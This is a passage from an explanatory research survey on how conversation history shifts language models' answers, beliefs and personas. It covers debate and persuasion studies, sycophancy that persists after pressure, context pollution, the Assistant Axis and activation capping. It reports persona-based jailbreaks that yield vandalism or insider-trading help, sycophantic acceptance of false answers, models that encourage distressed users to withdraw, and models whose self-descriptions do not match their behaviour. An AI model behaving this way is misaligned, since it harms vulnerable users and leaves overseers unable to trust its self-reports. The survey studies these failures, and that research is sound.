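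A further test comes closer to isolating the effect of the conversation history. After revealing every piece of the instruction, the simulated user told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, restated the whole instruction in one message and asked it to try again. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59 to 77, but it had scored 93 when the full instruction opened the conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so the remaining 16-point gap seems to come from the earlier turns. Those turns included both the user's scattered messages and the model's failed attempts, and this test doesn't separate their effects.

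The 39% drop was measured on one generation of models and one set of tasks, and some models and tasks show little or no drop. GPT-4o translated a document no worse when it received two sentences at a time than when it received the whole document, presumably because it could translate each sentence without revising the others. Newer models also do better on some tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition, although losses were larger in math and database work. Across the eight models it tested, adding a clarification that changed neither the task nor the correct answer lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that, in systems that look up documents before answering, at least one model retained nearly all of its single-turn performance.

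### Taking the earlier replies away

If a model's own replies are part of the problem, deleting them should help. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this on 48 of the split math problems. In one version the model saw the full conversation at each turn, and in the other it saw only the user's messages.

| Model | Solved with its replies | Solved without them | Solved only without them | Solved only with them |
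|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 12 | 2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 16 | 2 |

The test uses only the last two columns, because problems that a model solved in both versions, or in neither, don't favour either version. If the replies made no difference, each remaining problem would be equally likely to fall in either column. A split at least as lopsided as 16 to 2 would then occur about once in 760 tries, and one at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 about once in 77. Llama-4 Scout's split of 6 to 1, or a more lopsided one, would occur once in 8 tries, which is weak evidence on its own.

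When Mistral-7B could see its earlier replies, it tended to keep saying that it needed more information, even after the user had supplied the last piece. Laban and colleagues had blamed models for the opposite fault, answering too soon. In both cases, the model continued doing what it had already been doing.

Deleting the replies also shortened the history, so Şenol attributes the gain to the deletion as a whole and not to the content of the replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* controlled for length. In tests of five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, it replaced every earlier reply in split conversations with the word "Acknowledged". In a subset of 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word to match the length of the original reply gave a gain of 0.068, so length explains almost none of the improvement.

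Over all 2,973 conversations, however, the gain was only 0.027, a small fraction of the 21 and 29 points that GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gained in Şenol's test. Şenol used older and mostly small models on math problems, while the larger study averaged over six kinds of task. The effects of helpful and harmful replies can also cancel out in an average. When the researchers edited one reply at a time, most edits changed nothing, but a few made the conversation succeed. Still, removing all of a model's own replies should recover more than this if they caused most of the loss in split conversations, so receiving the instruction in pieces is probably a large part of the difficulty in itself.

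These tests used artificial conversations. Huang and colleagues' *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, the comparison of full and shortened histories mentioned earlier, instead used 350 logged conversations between people and chatbots. Four models wrote new replies, and GPT-5 judged them. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies generally worked as well as the full text. Replacing the earlier replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, and deleting the entire conversation lowered it a lot. The earlier replies came from the logs, so other models had written them. When the histories contained each model's own replies instead, two of the four models did better without them.

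Huang and colleagues also looked for faults that had spread from one reply to the next, which they call context pollution. In one case, a user asked for code for a method called UMAP and later for a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code that caused a bug in the t-SNE code. An automated check found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14%, and in 39% of conversations. The researchers then had the model write 96 of these replies again, with all the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length. The check found no pollution in the new versions.

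This supports the view that the content of earlier replies causes the faults in later ones, but 0 out of 96 overstates the effect. The researchers had selected these replies because they were faulty, so some would have been free of faults if the model had tried again with the same history. A retest baseline would show how many. A reply is also unlikely to carry over a mistake from text that is no longer in the history.

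Much longer conversations can go wrong in a way that resampling does not reveal. In a second experiment, Şenol had three models track a changing quantity, such as the stock in several warehouses, over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When the program replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy after turn 20 stayed between 65% and 71%. The summary removed the old replies, shortened the text and supplied the right figures all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change helped.

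Şenol also sampled three replies from GPT-4o-mini at each turn, using the same conversation history for all three. As accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the wording of the three replies became slightly more alike. Their final answers did come to agree less often, but this decline was slow and came long after most of the accuracy was lost. Close agreement among resampled replies is therefore not evidence that they are correct.

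### When the user wants consistency

Conversations often need later answers to depend on earlier ones. A novelist who asks for chapter two wants the characters from chapter one, and a programmer wants the same variable names. In the logged conversations, about 64% of the users' later messages followed up on something earlier. For those messages, the judge preferred the reply GPT-5.2 generated without its earlier answers in context only about 30% of the time. Armstrong also concedes that removing the coupling between answers may be undesirable in tasks that require consistency.

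The objection is right that depending on earlier answers is not a defect in itself, but that doesn't justify much of what the experiments found. A usefully consistent model keeps what the user has accepted and drops what the user has corrected. In the most common kind of pollution Huang and colleagues found, the model kept the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. A model also has no reason to keep imitating a draft it has just judged to be wrong.

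Models also don't reliably preserve the correct parts of their earlier work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks over eight turns of changes. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had previously been correct, even though the earlier code was in the conversation history. Later turns rarely restored the lost behaviour.

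Even when a later answer should depend on an earlier one, that dependence is a problem for anyone measuring a model's dispositions. An answer at turn ten that sensibly follows a decision made at turn two doesn't show how the model would answer in a conversation where that decision was still open.

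## How users' messages and reading material shift stated views

A user who argues with a chat model or pastes in a long document adds text to the conversation history, as the model's own answers do. A later answer may change because that text contains good reasons, or only because the history now favors one side. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models changed their stated views and actions after conversations and reading.

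### Asking before and after

In each trial, the researchers asked a question, gave the model a task that added text to the conversation history, and then asked the same question again. To state a view, the model chose between two opposing statements or rated its agreement from 0 to 100. To measure actions, the researchers asked what it would do in a situation or gave it software tools and a job. In one job, the model had to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents at a border checkpoint. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side of the issue each action favoured.

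There were four tasks:

- Debate: two models took opposite sides and argued for ten rounds.
- Persuasion: one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's answer with a single technique, such as giving information or appealing to empathy.
- Reading: the model read and summarized up to 80,000 words of a political text. Half of the 14 texts leaned conservative and half progressive.
- Research: the model looked up one of those texts on the web and wrote a report.

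The debate and persuasion tests used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline requests that a model might refuse. The reading and research tests used 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated views that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for a persuader that relied on information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
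|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

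GPT-5's shift in stated views was 54.7% after debate and 1.7% after research, but the two tasks used different questions, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more powerful debate is. Part of debate's effect also comes from the model's own earlier arguments, which fill the conversation history.

Geng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 after two to ten rounds of persuasion. The models' stated views shifted early and then levelled off, but their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Someone who stopped testing once the stated views settled would miss much of the change in actions.

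### How much of the shift could be chance

Geng and colleagues don't report asking any question twice without a task in between, so the study has no retest baseline. Their significance tests for reading and research compare the share of changed answers with zero. A share can't be negative, so any randomness in the answers pushes it above zero even if the reading had no effect.

Suppose a model chooses one of the two statements with probability *p*, and the task doesn't change *p*. Two independent answers then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 2% if *p* is 0.99, 18% if it is 0.9, and never more than 50%. Chance alone therefore can't explain GPT-5's 72.7% after persuasion, and it could come close to the 54.7% after debate only if GPT-5 chose each statement about half the time on nearly every question. The smaller figures are weaker evidence that the task changed the model's answers.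 Chance would produce DeepSeek's 12.2% after reading if the model gave its usual answer about 93% of the time.

Other studies suggest that this much randomness is plausible. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked models each yes-or-no question ten times with no earlier conversation, and 95.9% of the answers agreed with the majority for that question. Two answers to the same question, picked at random, would differ at most about 9% of the time. Most of the questions had a clear answer, however, and answers to contested questions are likely to vary more. Repeatability also differs a lot between models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had models answer a survey 20 times as the same 30 simulated people. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87.

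In the table, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political views after research, so chance is unlikely to explain the 13.5% it changed after reading. Its actions changed about equally often after both tasks, as did those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those changes could be mostly noise in the choice of action or in the judging.

The direction of the changes also helps distinguish real influence from noise, because random changes should largely cancel out. After the seven conservative texts, Grok 4's ratings moved an average of 10 to 56 points away from the side it had first taken, depending on the text. This is hard to attribute to chance. After the seven progressive texts, its average rating moved by 1.2 points at most, although 14% to 28% of its choices between the two statements changed. Those changes may be noise, or real movements on different questions may have cancelled out.

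The debate and persuasion figures may also be inflated because Geng and colleagues picked questions on which different models disagreed. A question could enter that set because a model gave an unusual first answer, and the model would then tend to return to its usual answer regardless of what anyone said to it.

### Debates between newer models

There appears to be no direct replication on 2026 models, and the nearest evidence points to smaller shifts. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), debaters ended with the answer they had started with in 92% to 97% of cases. Even when the researchers instructed one side to oppose whatever the other said, Qwen3.8-27B's probability of giving its original answer fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Geng and colleagues used different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models change their answers less readily.

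*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) included the control that Geng and colleagues lacked, a group of Qwen3.5-9B agents that exchanged no messages. On moral trade-offs, debate raised the rate of unanimous agreement by 37 percentage points compared with this control. But on moral and policy questions, the answers that researchers obtained privately changed up to 19 percentage points less often with debate than without it. Debate can evidently increase agreement while reducing the number of changed answers, so that number is a poor measure of influence.

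### What the user disclosed earlier

A user can affect later replies without arguing for anything. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) had a user simulator disclose personal information to four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at planned depths from public facts to emotional vulnerability. In one comparison, some conversations deepened gradually and others were deep throughout. In another, some became shallower and others stayed shallow. The researchers then added the same new disclosure to both histories in each comparison and scored the replies on 26 behaviours.

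The scores differed in 119 of 832 comparisons, or 14%, after a correction designed to limit false positives to about 5% of the differences found. Whether the model accepted the user's own account differed most often, in 18 of 32 comparisons. In one example, the user described concentrating on work and climbing. After the gradually deepening conversation, Qwen3-32B praised this as a "smart and protective" use of energy, but after the conversation that was deep throughout, it called it a "shield" against the user's real feelings.

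The order of the disclosures hardly mattered. Rearranging them while keeping their average and greatest depth the same produced only 6 differences in 832 comparisons. Making the conversation deeper and keeping it deep for longer produced 85 differences in 416 comparisons. Varying average depth on its own produced very few. Kwok and colleagues can't say whether depth, duration or recency caused the larger effect.

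The effect also persisted after the conversation moved to shallow talk. Of 38 differences present at the end of a deep stretch, 30 were still detectable four turns later, and the median effect was 58% of its original size. One user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project. Several practical turns later, the user mentioned having to find the project's instructions, and the model's reply included advice on what to do if the search set off another attack.

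### Facts that the user has replaced

Someone booking a trip might ask for a cheap hotel and later decide on an expensive one. The word "cheap" is still in the history, and the model must treat it as out of date to reply well. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) examined how eight models handle such changes in conversations about bookings and similar services.

The researchers built 214 pairs of conversations for each model. The first value, such as "cheap", appeared at the same place in both conversations, and only a closing remark determined whether it still applied or a second value had replaced it. The researchers then blocked the model from reading the first value and measured how much that value's log-probability fell relative to the second's. The average fall was 14.66 when the first value still applied and 6.31 when the user had replaced it. A fall of 6.31 means that the outdated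 mention had raised the odds of the old value over the new one by a factor of about 550.

Some fall is inevitable, because blocking the only mention of a value makes that value harder to produce. The difference between the two figures shows that the replacement affects the models' output, but it doesn't always lead them to the right choice. In a test with pairs of conversations that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured the valid value in both conversations for 2.7% of pairs, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so for 72.1%.

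The outdated value can also gain influence relative to the new one as the conversation continues. Immediately after the change, all eight models depended more on the mention of the new value than on the mention of the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the mention of the old value.

### Giving way to disagreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether its effects end when the user stops pressing. A scripted user argued for a fixed wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, first gently and then insistently, and finally asked the model to ignore all of this and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer after this request with its probability in a conversation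 without pressure.

The seven open-weight models often failed to recover. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions, the wrong answer remained 66 percentage points more likely for Mistral-7B and 27 points more likely for Qwen2.5-14B. On questions about common misconceptions, the larger Qwen models had almost returned to normal. Several verbal remedies were tried, including having the user admit they had been wrong, but each restored the original behaviour in only 2 or 3 of 14 combinations of model and question set. Deleting the pressure from the conversation history restored it in all 14.

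Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a model accepts a user's false answer. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in two wordings. The user then contradicted the answer, asserted a false one, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority, stopping as soon as the model accepted the false answer. Llama 3.2 3B accepted it on 96% of its questions and Qwen 3.5 9B on 55%.

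The researchers then branched each conversation at the point of acceptance and asked the question again with different versions of the history. In 46 cases, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 16 times with the full history and 42 times when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in this test showed no reliable difference.

These rates depend heavily on the script. When Dutta and colleagues replaced a standard one-message contradiction with twelve others, models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average. Ordinary disagreement also had milder effects than the full sequence of pressure. Qwen 3.5 4B gave way to ordinary disagreement only three times, while Llama 3.2 3B did so 47 times. Llama recovered in 32 of those 47 cases with the full history and in 39 in a new conversation.

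Dutta and colleagues tried to keep earlier turns from misleading the model by having it answer again without the earlier conversation whenever it changed its answer. Persistent false answers fell from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of questions where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the method discarded good evidence too.

### Context as evidence

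Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a general account of why the history has these effects. On their view, training gives a model a stock of latent concepts, which are hidden patterns that might lie behind a text, such as a type of speaker. The history *h* is evidence about which concept *c* applies, and the reply follows from the concepts weighted by that evidence:

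p(y | h) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | h), where p(c | h) is proportional to p(h | c) × p(c)

Here p(c) is the weight a concept has before the conversation begins, and p(h | c) is how well the concept predicts the history. The second formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

When only one concept and its opposite are in play, the evidence adds up on the log-odds scale. After *N* examples that all point to *c*,

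log-odds of c = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

where *b* is the starting log-odds, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α reduces the contribution of later examples. Suppose *b* is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The concept starts with a probability of 0.2%, and after 9 examples it has only reached 5%. It then climbs to 27% after 25 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. A model can therefore seem unaffected by a long run of messages and then change its answers quite quickly, although each message contributed something all along.

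Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with histories of up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no as, for example, a narcissist would. They also strengthened or weakened the concept by altering the model's internal activations. Their formula predicted the probability of a matching answer closely, with a correlation of 0.98 at strengths they hadn't used to fit it. But every example in a history pointed the same way, so the result doesn't show that the formula works for mixed evidence or for arguments. Some effects of context don't build up like this. In Temkit's tests, where the history consisted of the model's own verdicts, 50 earlier turns shifted the next verdict no more than 5 did.

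The account also leaves open what a user's objection is evidence of. It is some evidence that the answer was wrong, but also that this is the kind of conversation in which the assistant backs down, and a model trained to continue text may infer the latter. That inference could be accurate about how such conversations go and still be a bad reason to change a factual answer. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models update more coherently, but it tested models without chat training, and coherence doesn't show which inference a chat model is making.

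### When a shift is reasonable

A model should become somewhat less confident when a user disagrees with it. Suppose a model is 95% sure of an answer, and users object to 10% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. An objection is then six times as likely if the answer is wrong, so the model's confidence should fall from 95% to about 76%. It should express more doubt but keep its answer, and if the same user repeats the objection, its confidence should change little further.

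In practice nobody knows these percentages. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) avoids the problem by using closed puzzles, such as finding the fault in a circuit, where software can compute the right belief after every turn. Software cannot do this for moral and political questions, but an investigator can vary the history in ways that should or should not matter and compare the shifts with the retest baseline.

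One test is to present the same conclusion with a strong argument, a weak one or none. A reasonable shift should be largest for the strong argument. Dutta and colleagues ran something close to this on 115 cases in which three models had already given way once. After an unsupported claim from the user, the models answered correctly 110 times if the claim was true and 7 times if it was false. Adding evidence against the false claim raised the second number only to 33. Shnaidman's models responded much better to evidence. When a trusted source accompanied the question, accuracy rose from 37% to 93% even with the pressure still in the conversation history, although the source came from the benchmark and was therefore unusually helpful. Geng and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 changed its view more often in response to information than to endorsements by admired people (27% against 15%),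 while GPT-OSS-120B changed its view equally often for both.

A second test swaps the message for irrelevant text of the same length. Such text is not evidence for or against a claim, so it should not change the answer. Geng and colleagues tried a partial version by masking the sentences most related to each survey question. With 200 sentences masked in each conservative text, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers on the ten topics tested, the same as with the full text. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information. However, the rest of a long conservative book is still relevant to a political question, so this result doesn't establish a fault in the model. Repetition makes a cleaner test, because a second copy of a passage contains no new evidence. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that repeating a passage could change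 which answer a model preferred, though the effect levelled off as more copies were added.

A third test is to reverse the order of the messages. Bayes' theorem multiplies the evidence together, and the product is the same in any order, so two independent arguments should have the same combined effect whichever comes first. Order made little difference in the disclosure histories of Kwok and colleagues. Dutta and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 4B accepted false answers 27 percentage points more often when they spread the same pressure over several turns than when they put it all in the last one. The other two models showed no reliable difference.

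The order test works only for messages whose meaning doesn't depend on their order. A user who asks for a cheap hotel and then switches to an expensive one should get a different booking from a user who does the reverse. Passing the test is also weak evidence of good judgment, because a model that gave every unsupported claim the same excessive weight would pass too.

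## Persona framing and persona drift

A model's persona is the character it speaks as. A user can change the model's answers by assigning it a persona, as well as by arguing with it. A system prompt can assign one too, for instance by telling the model to act as an economist. The persona can also change gradually without such an instruction, as the conversation comes to resemble one that a different speaker would have.

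### What an assigned character changes

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how firmly three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) hold to their default character, the helpful AI assistant. A role often changes the job a model describes without changing its identity. When the researchers told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model developed at Alibaba. After they altered its activations to weaken the default character, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

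A role can also change the advice a model gives. When Llama played an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. When the researchers strengthened its default character, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators, even though the instruction to play the extremist was still in the history. Across 1,100 pairs of a role and a harmful question, the three models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the role. These roles were designed to make models comply, so a gardener or a tax adviser would have a much smaller effect.

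Events in a conversation can also change how a model plays a character. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) tested this by giving eight models 100 personas and telling them about 11 life events. In all eight models, news of an event moved scores on a 44-question personality inventory by more than the retest baseline. The changes measured immediately correlated with those measured after a change of topic (0.33 to 0.71), so the event affected more than the next reply.

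### How the Assistant Axis is computed

Lu and colleagues looked for the default character in the activations, the lists of numbers inside each layer. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They drew up 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts for each role and 240 questions for all of them. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. It gave another 1,200 replies as itself, with an ordinary system prompt or none.
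2. A second model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers discarded the failures and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies. This average is the role vector. Full and partial performances of a role had separate vectors, so each model ended up with between 377 and 463.
3. They averaged the activations of the default replies in the same way and subtracted the mean of the fully played role vectors. The difference is the Assistant Axis.
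4. For each later turn in a conversation, they averaged the activations over the model's reply and measured how far along the axis the result lay. This number is the projection, and a high one means that the reply resembles the default Assistant.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the default replies average (4, 1) and the role vectors average (1, 1), the axis points along the first number. A reply at (2, 5) has a projection of 2, a third of the way from the average role to the Assistant. The second number doesn't affect the projection, however unusual it is.

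To check that the axis was not an artefact of subtracting one average from another, the researchers searched for the direction along which the role vectors differed most, without using the default replies. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and reviewers. It was similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction). Pushing base models toward the Assistant end of the axis produced more text written as if by therapists and consultants. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that a model learns before it is trained as an assistant.

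### Which messages move a model along the axis

To follow the projection through conversations, Lu and colleagues had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play the user. Each held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each tested model on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

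The researchers then sorted the user messages by the projection of the next reply. Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and practical how-to questions kept the projection high. Four kinds of message led to low projections: pressing the model to reflect on its own workings, demanding an account of its experience, asking for a particular literary voice, and disclosing emotional distress. One user complained that the model was "still hedging", and another asked what the air tastes like when the tokens run out.

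The meaning of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's projection, but only 10% of the variation in how far the projection had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

The figure for movement looks low, but it is roughly what a model with no memory would produce. Let the projection at turn *t* be f(u_t) plus random noise, where f(u_t) is the pull of the latest message. Movement then depends on the previous message as well, because that message set the starting point. If R² is the share of the variation in position that the latest message explains, and ρ is the correlation between the pulls of successive messages, the share of the movement it explains is

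(1 − ρ)² × R² / (2 × (1 − ρR²))

With an R² of 0.65 and a ρ of 0.5, the result is 12%. Much of what looks like gradual persona drift could therefore be the model responding to each message in turn as the user moves toward more personal subjects.

We can't settle this with the regression, because the latest message also carries information about earlier turns. For example, a user complains of hedging only after the model has hedged. Sending the same message after different histories is a cleaner test, and Lu and colleagues did this in one of their experiments. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with the same 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. Distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in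 compliance between openings. Much of the rest depends on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, for example, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The role instruction stayed in the history throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of an assigned character, not slow drift.

Models can also move back. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of an information broker who helped with insider trading, and its projection dropped. Requests for ordinary explanations gradually raised it again. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but by the time the user asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the sampled replies, so a single transcript would have shown only one of the two outcomes.

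### Activation capping

If low projections cause bad replies, preventing them should help. Activation capping does this by setting a floor, τ, under the projection. At each token, the software replaces the activations *h* with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis scaled to length 1 and h · v is the projection. When the projection is above the floor, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. In the two-number example, a floor of 3 would move the reply at (2, 5) to (3, 5) and leave one at (3.5, 5) alone.

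Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers to the role-based attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They compared many combinations of floor and layers on the same tests and picked the best, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

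The evidence that capping prevents gradual drift is thinner, consisting of a few conversations that the researchers replayed with the cap on. In one, a user came to believe they were discovering a new theory of machine sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen called the user a "pioneer of the new kind of mind" without the cap, but with it, Qwen hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. In two others, Qwen and Llama had encouraged distressed users to withdraw from other people, and Llama had later endorsed a wish to leave the world behind. The capped models suggested contact with others instead. Lu and colleagues report that the replayed user messages still fitted the conversations reasonably well, though real users might have answered the capped replies differently.

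None of the three models was a frontier model, and all answered without a reasoning stage. Models also played the users in most of the conversations, though people checked that the transcripts seemed natural. A more basic limit is that the axis is only one direction. Even the whole set of directions that separate one role from another accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. As the angel and the demon show, a projection onto the axis measures how far a model is from its default character but not which character has replaced it.

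### Asking a persona about itself

Investigators can't inspect the internals of most commercial models in this way, so they often ask the model about its personality instead. The model's answers can stay the same while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) assigned personas to models and found that the models' descriptions of themselves remained stable and matched the assigned persona, while observers' ratings showed the persona tending to fade over long conversations.

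Self-reported scores can be higher or lower than observers' ratings. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had five models play patients and complete a standard symptom questionnaire as the conversation went on. Self-reported symptoms rose in four of the five. Observers' ratings also rose for Gemini and DeepSeek but fell for GPT 5.4. For GPT-OSS, the observers' score began 0.20 above the self-report and was 0.12 below it by the ninth exchange. An investigator therefore can't correct the self-reported scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

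Self-description is an unreliable guide to a model's default character as well. Contreras (2026) suspected that the problem might come from using personality tests written for people, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses a questionnaire about things that language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' actual replies was only 0.09. The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with model judges' ratings, so noisy ratings explain little of the gap. Models reported their wordiness somewhat more accurately, with a correlation of 0.40.

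Other tests of default behaviour had similar results. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), questionnaire scores and behaviour in concrete scenarios differed by an average of 22.7 percentage points, and models often described themselves as more impulsive under emotion than they turned out to be. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how they typically behave on everyday tasks. Their answers did not reliably match what they most often did.

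Some evidence supports asking a model about its persona. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) compared the self-reports of 75 assigned personas with trait ratings from an outside community. The average correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the personas' behaviour in scenarios and 0.52 for their open-ended replies. Self-reports can evidently show whether a model has interpreted its assigned character correctly. But a model can still describe a character accurately after it has stopped behaving like that character.

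Replies to a direct question about identity can be hard to classify. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), three models coded the replies of agents whose persona the system kept in place. Under the original coding scheme, one coder counted 6 of 17 replies as identifying with the persona and another counted all 17. They disagreed over replies that named both the persona and the underlying model. The coders agreed under a later scheme, in which they judged which identity the word "I" referred to. Conversations could also appear to return to the persona when the agent's identity had not.

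A questionnaire score from the twentieth turn is evidence about how the model describes its persona after that history. To find out whether the persona has faded, an investigator needs turn-by-turn ratings of the ordinary replies. The questions can also disturb the conversation being measured. A questionnaire is a bounded task, and bounded tasks kept projections high in the Assistant Axis experiments. A question that names the persona also reminds the model of it. Asking in a separate branch keeps the questions and answers out of later turns, but a question can still affect its own answer.

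### Three causes of drift

When a model sounds different by the twentieth turn, an earlier instruction may have lost influence, the model may be copying the user's manner, or it may have taken on another character. These causes can look alike in a transcript, but they lead to different predictions about the model's behavior.

| Cause | What should change | What should undo the change |
|---|---|---|
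| Fading instructions | Assigned traits weaken and default habits return | Repeating the instruction late in the conversation |
| Imitation of the user's register | Tone and vocabulary, with the substance mostly intact | Rewriting the user's messages in plain language |
| Adoption of another character | Claims about itself, values and advice, even on unrelated subjects | Removing the turns that established the character |

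Instructions may fade because of attention, the way a model weighs earlier tokens. As the conversation grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller part of the text and may receive less attention. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation after finding significant drift within eight rounds of LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later experiments in which models followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer and eventually returned to their default behavior.

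Fading instructions can't explain the drift in the Assistant Axis conversations. The models there had no system prompt, and they moved away from their default character, whereas fading instructions should move a model back toward it. The direction of drift is therefore a useful clue to its cause whenever the assigned persona differs clearly from the default.

When a model improves after a reminder of its persona, the reminder may not be the cause. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long coding sessions and inserted a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and demonstrated the required format. This improved compliance with four other strict formats by 8.1 percentage points. An exchange with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked just as well, so the improvement did not come from the persona reminder.

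Luo and Laban, in *SPASM*, describe "echoing", in which one model in a conversation gradually mirrors the other. Echoing also affects user simulators, so the simulated user in a test may drift along with the model being tested. A poetic reply to a poetic message could just be imitation of the user's register, the style of language suited to an occasion, such as a formal letter or a chat between friends. The Assistant Axis does not cleanly separate style from character, because traits such as "dramatic" and "enigmatic" lie toward its far end.

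Style and behaviour may not be fully separable. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, a model's score on the same trait varied by an average of 23.4 percentage points across four registers. An investigator who finds that a model's tone has changed should therefore check whether the substance of its answers has changed too, for example by asking a plainly worded factual or ethical question on a new subject. If the model answers as it would in a new conversation, imitation is the more likely explanation. If its answer has changed in a way that fits the new persona, the model has probably adopted a different character.

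The three causes can work together. A distressed user might write intimately, and the model might reply in the same tone. Those replies would then become evidence that the speaker is a devoted companion and not an assistant. By then, asking the user to write plainly might no longer be enough to restore the original behaviour.

### What the laboratories report about long conversations
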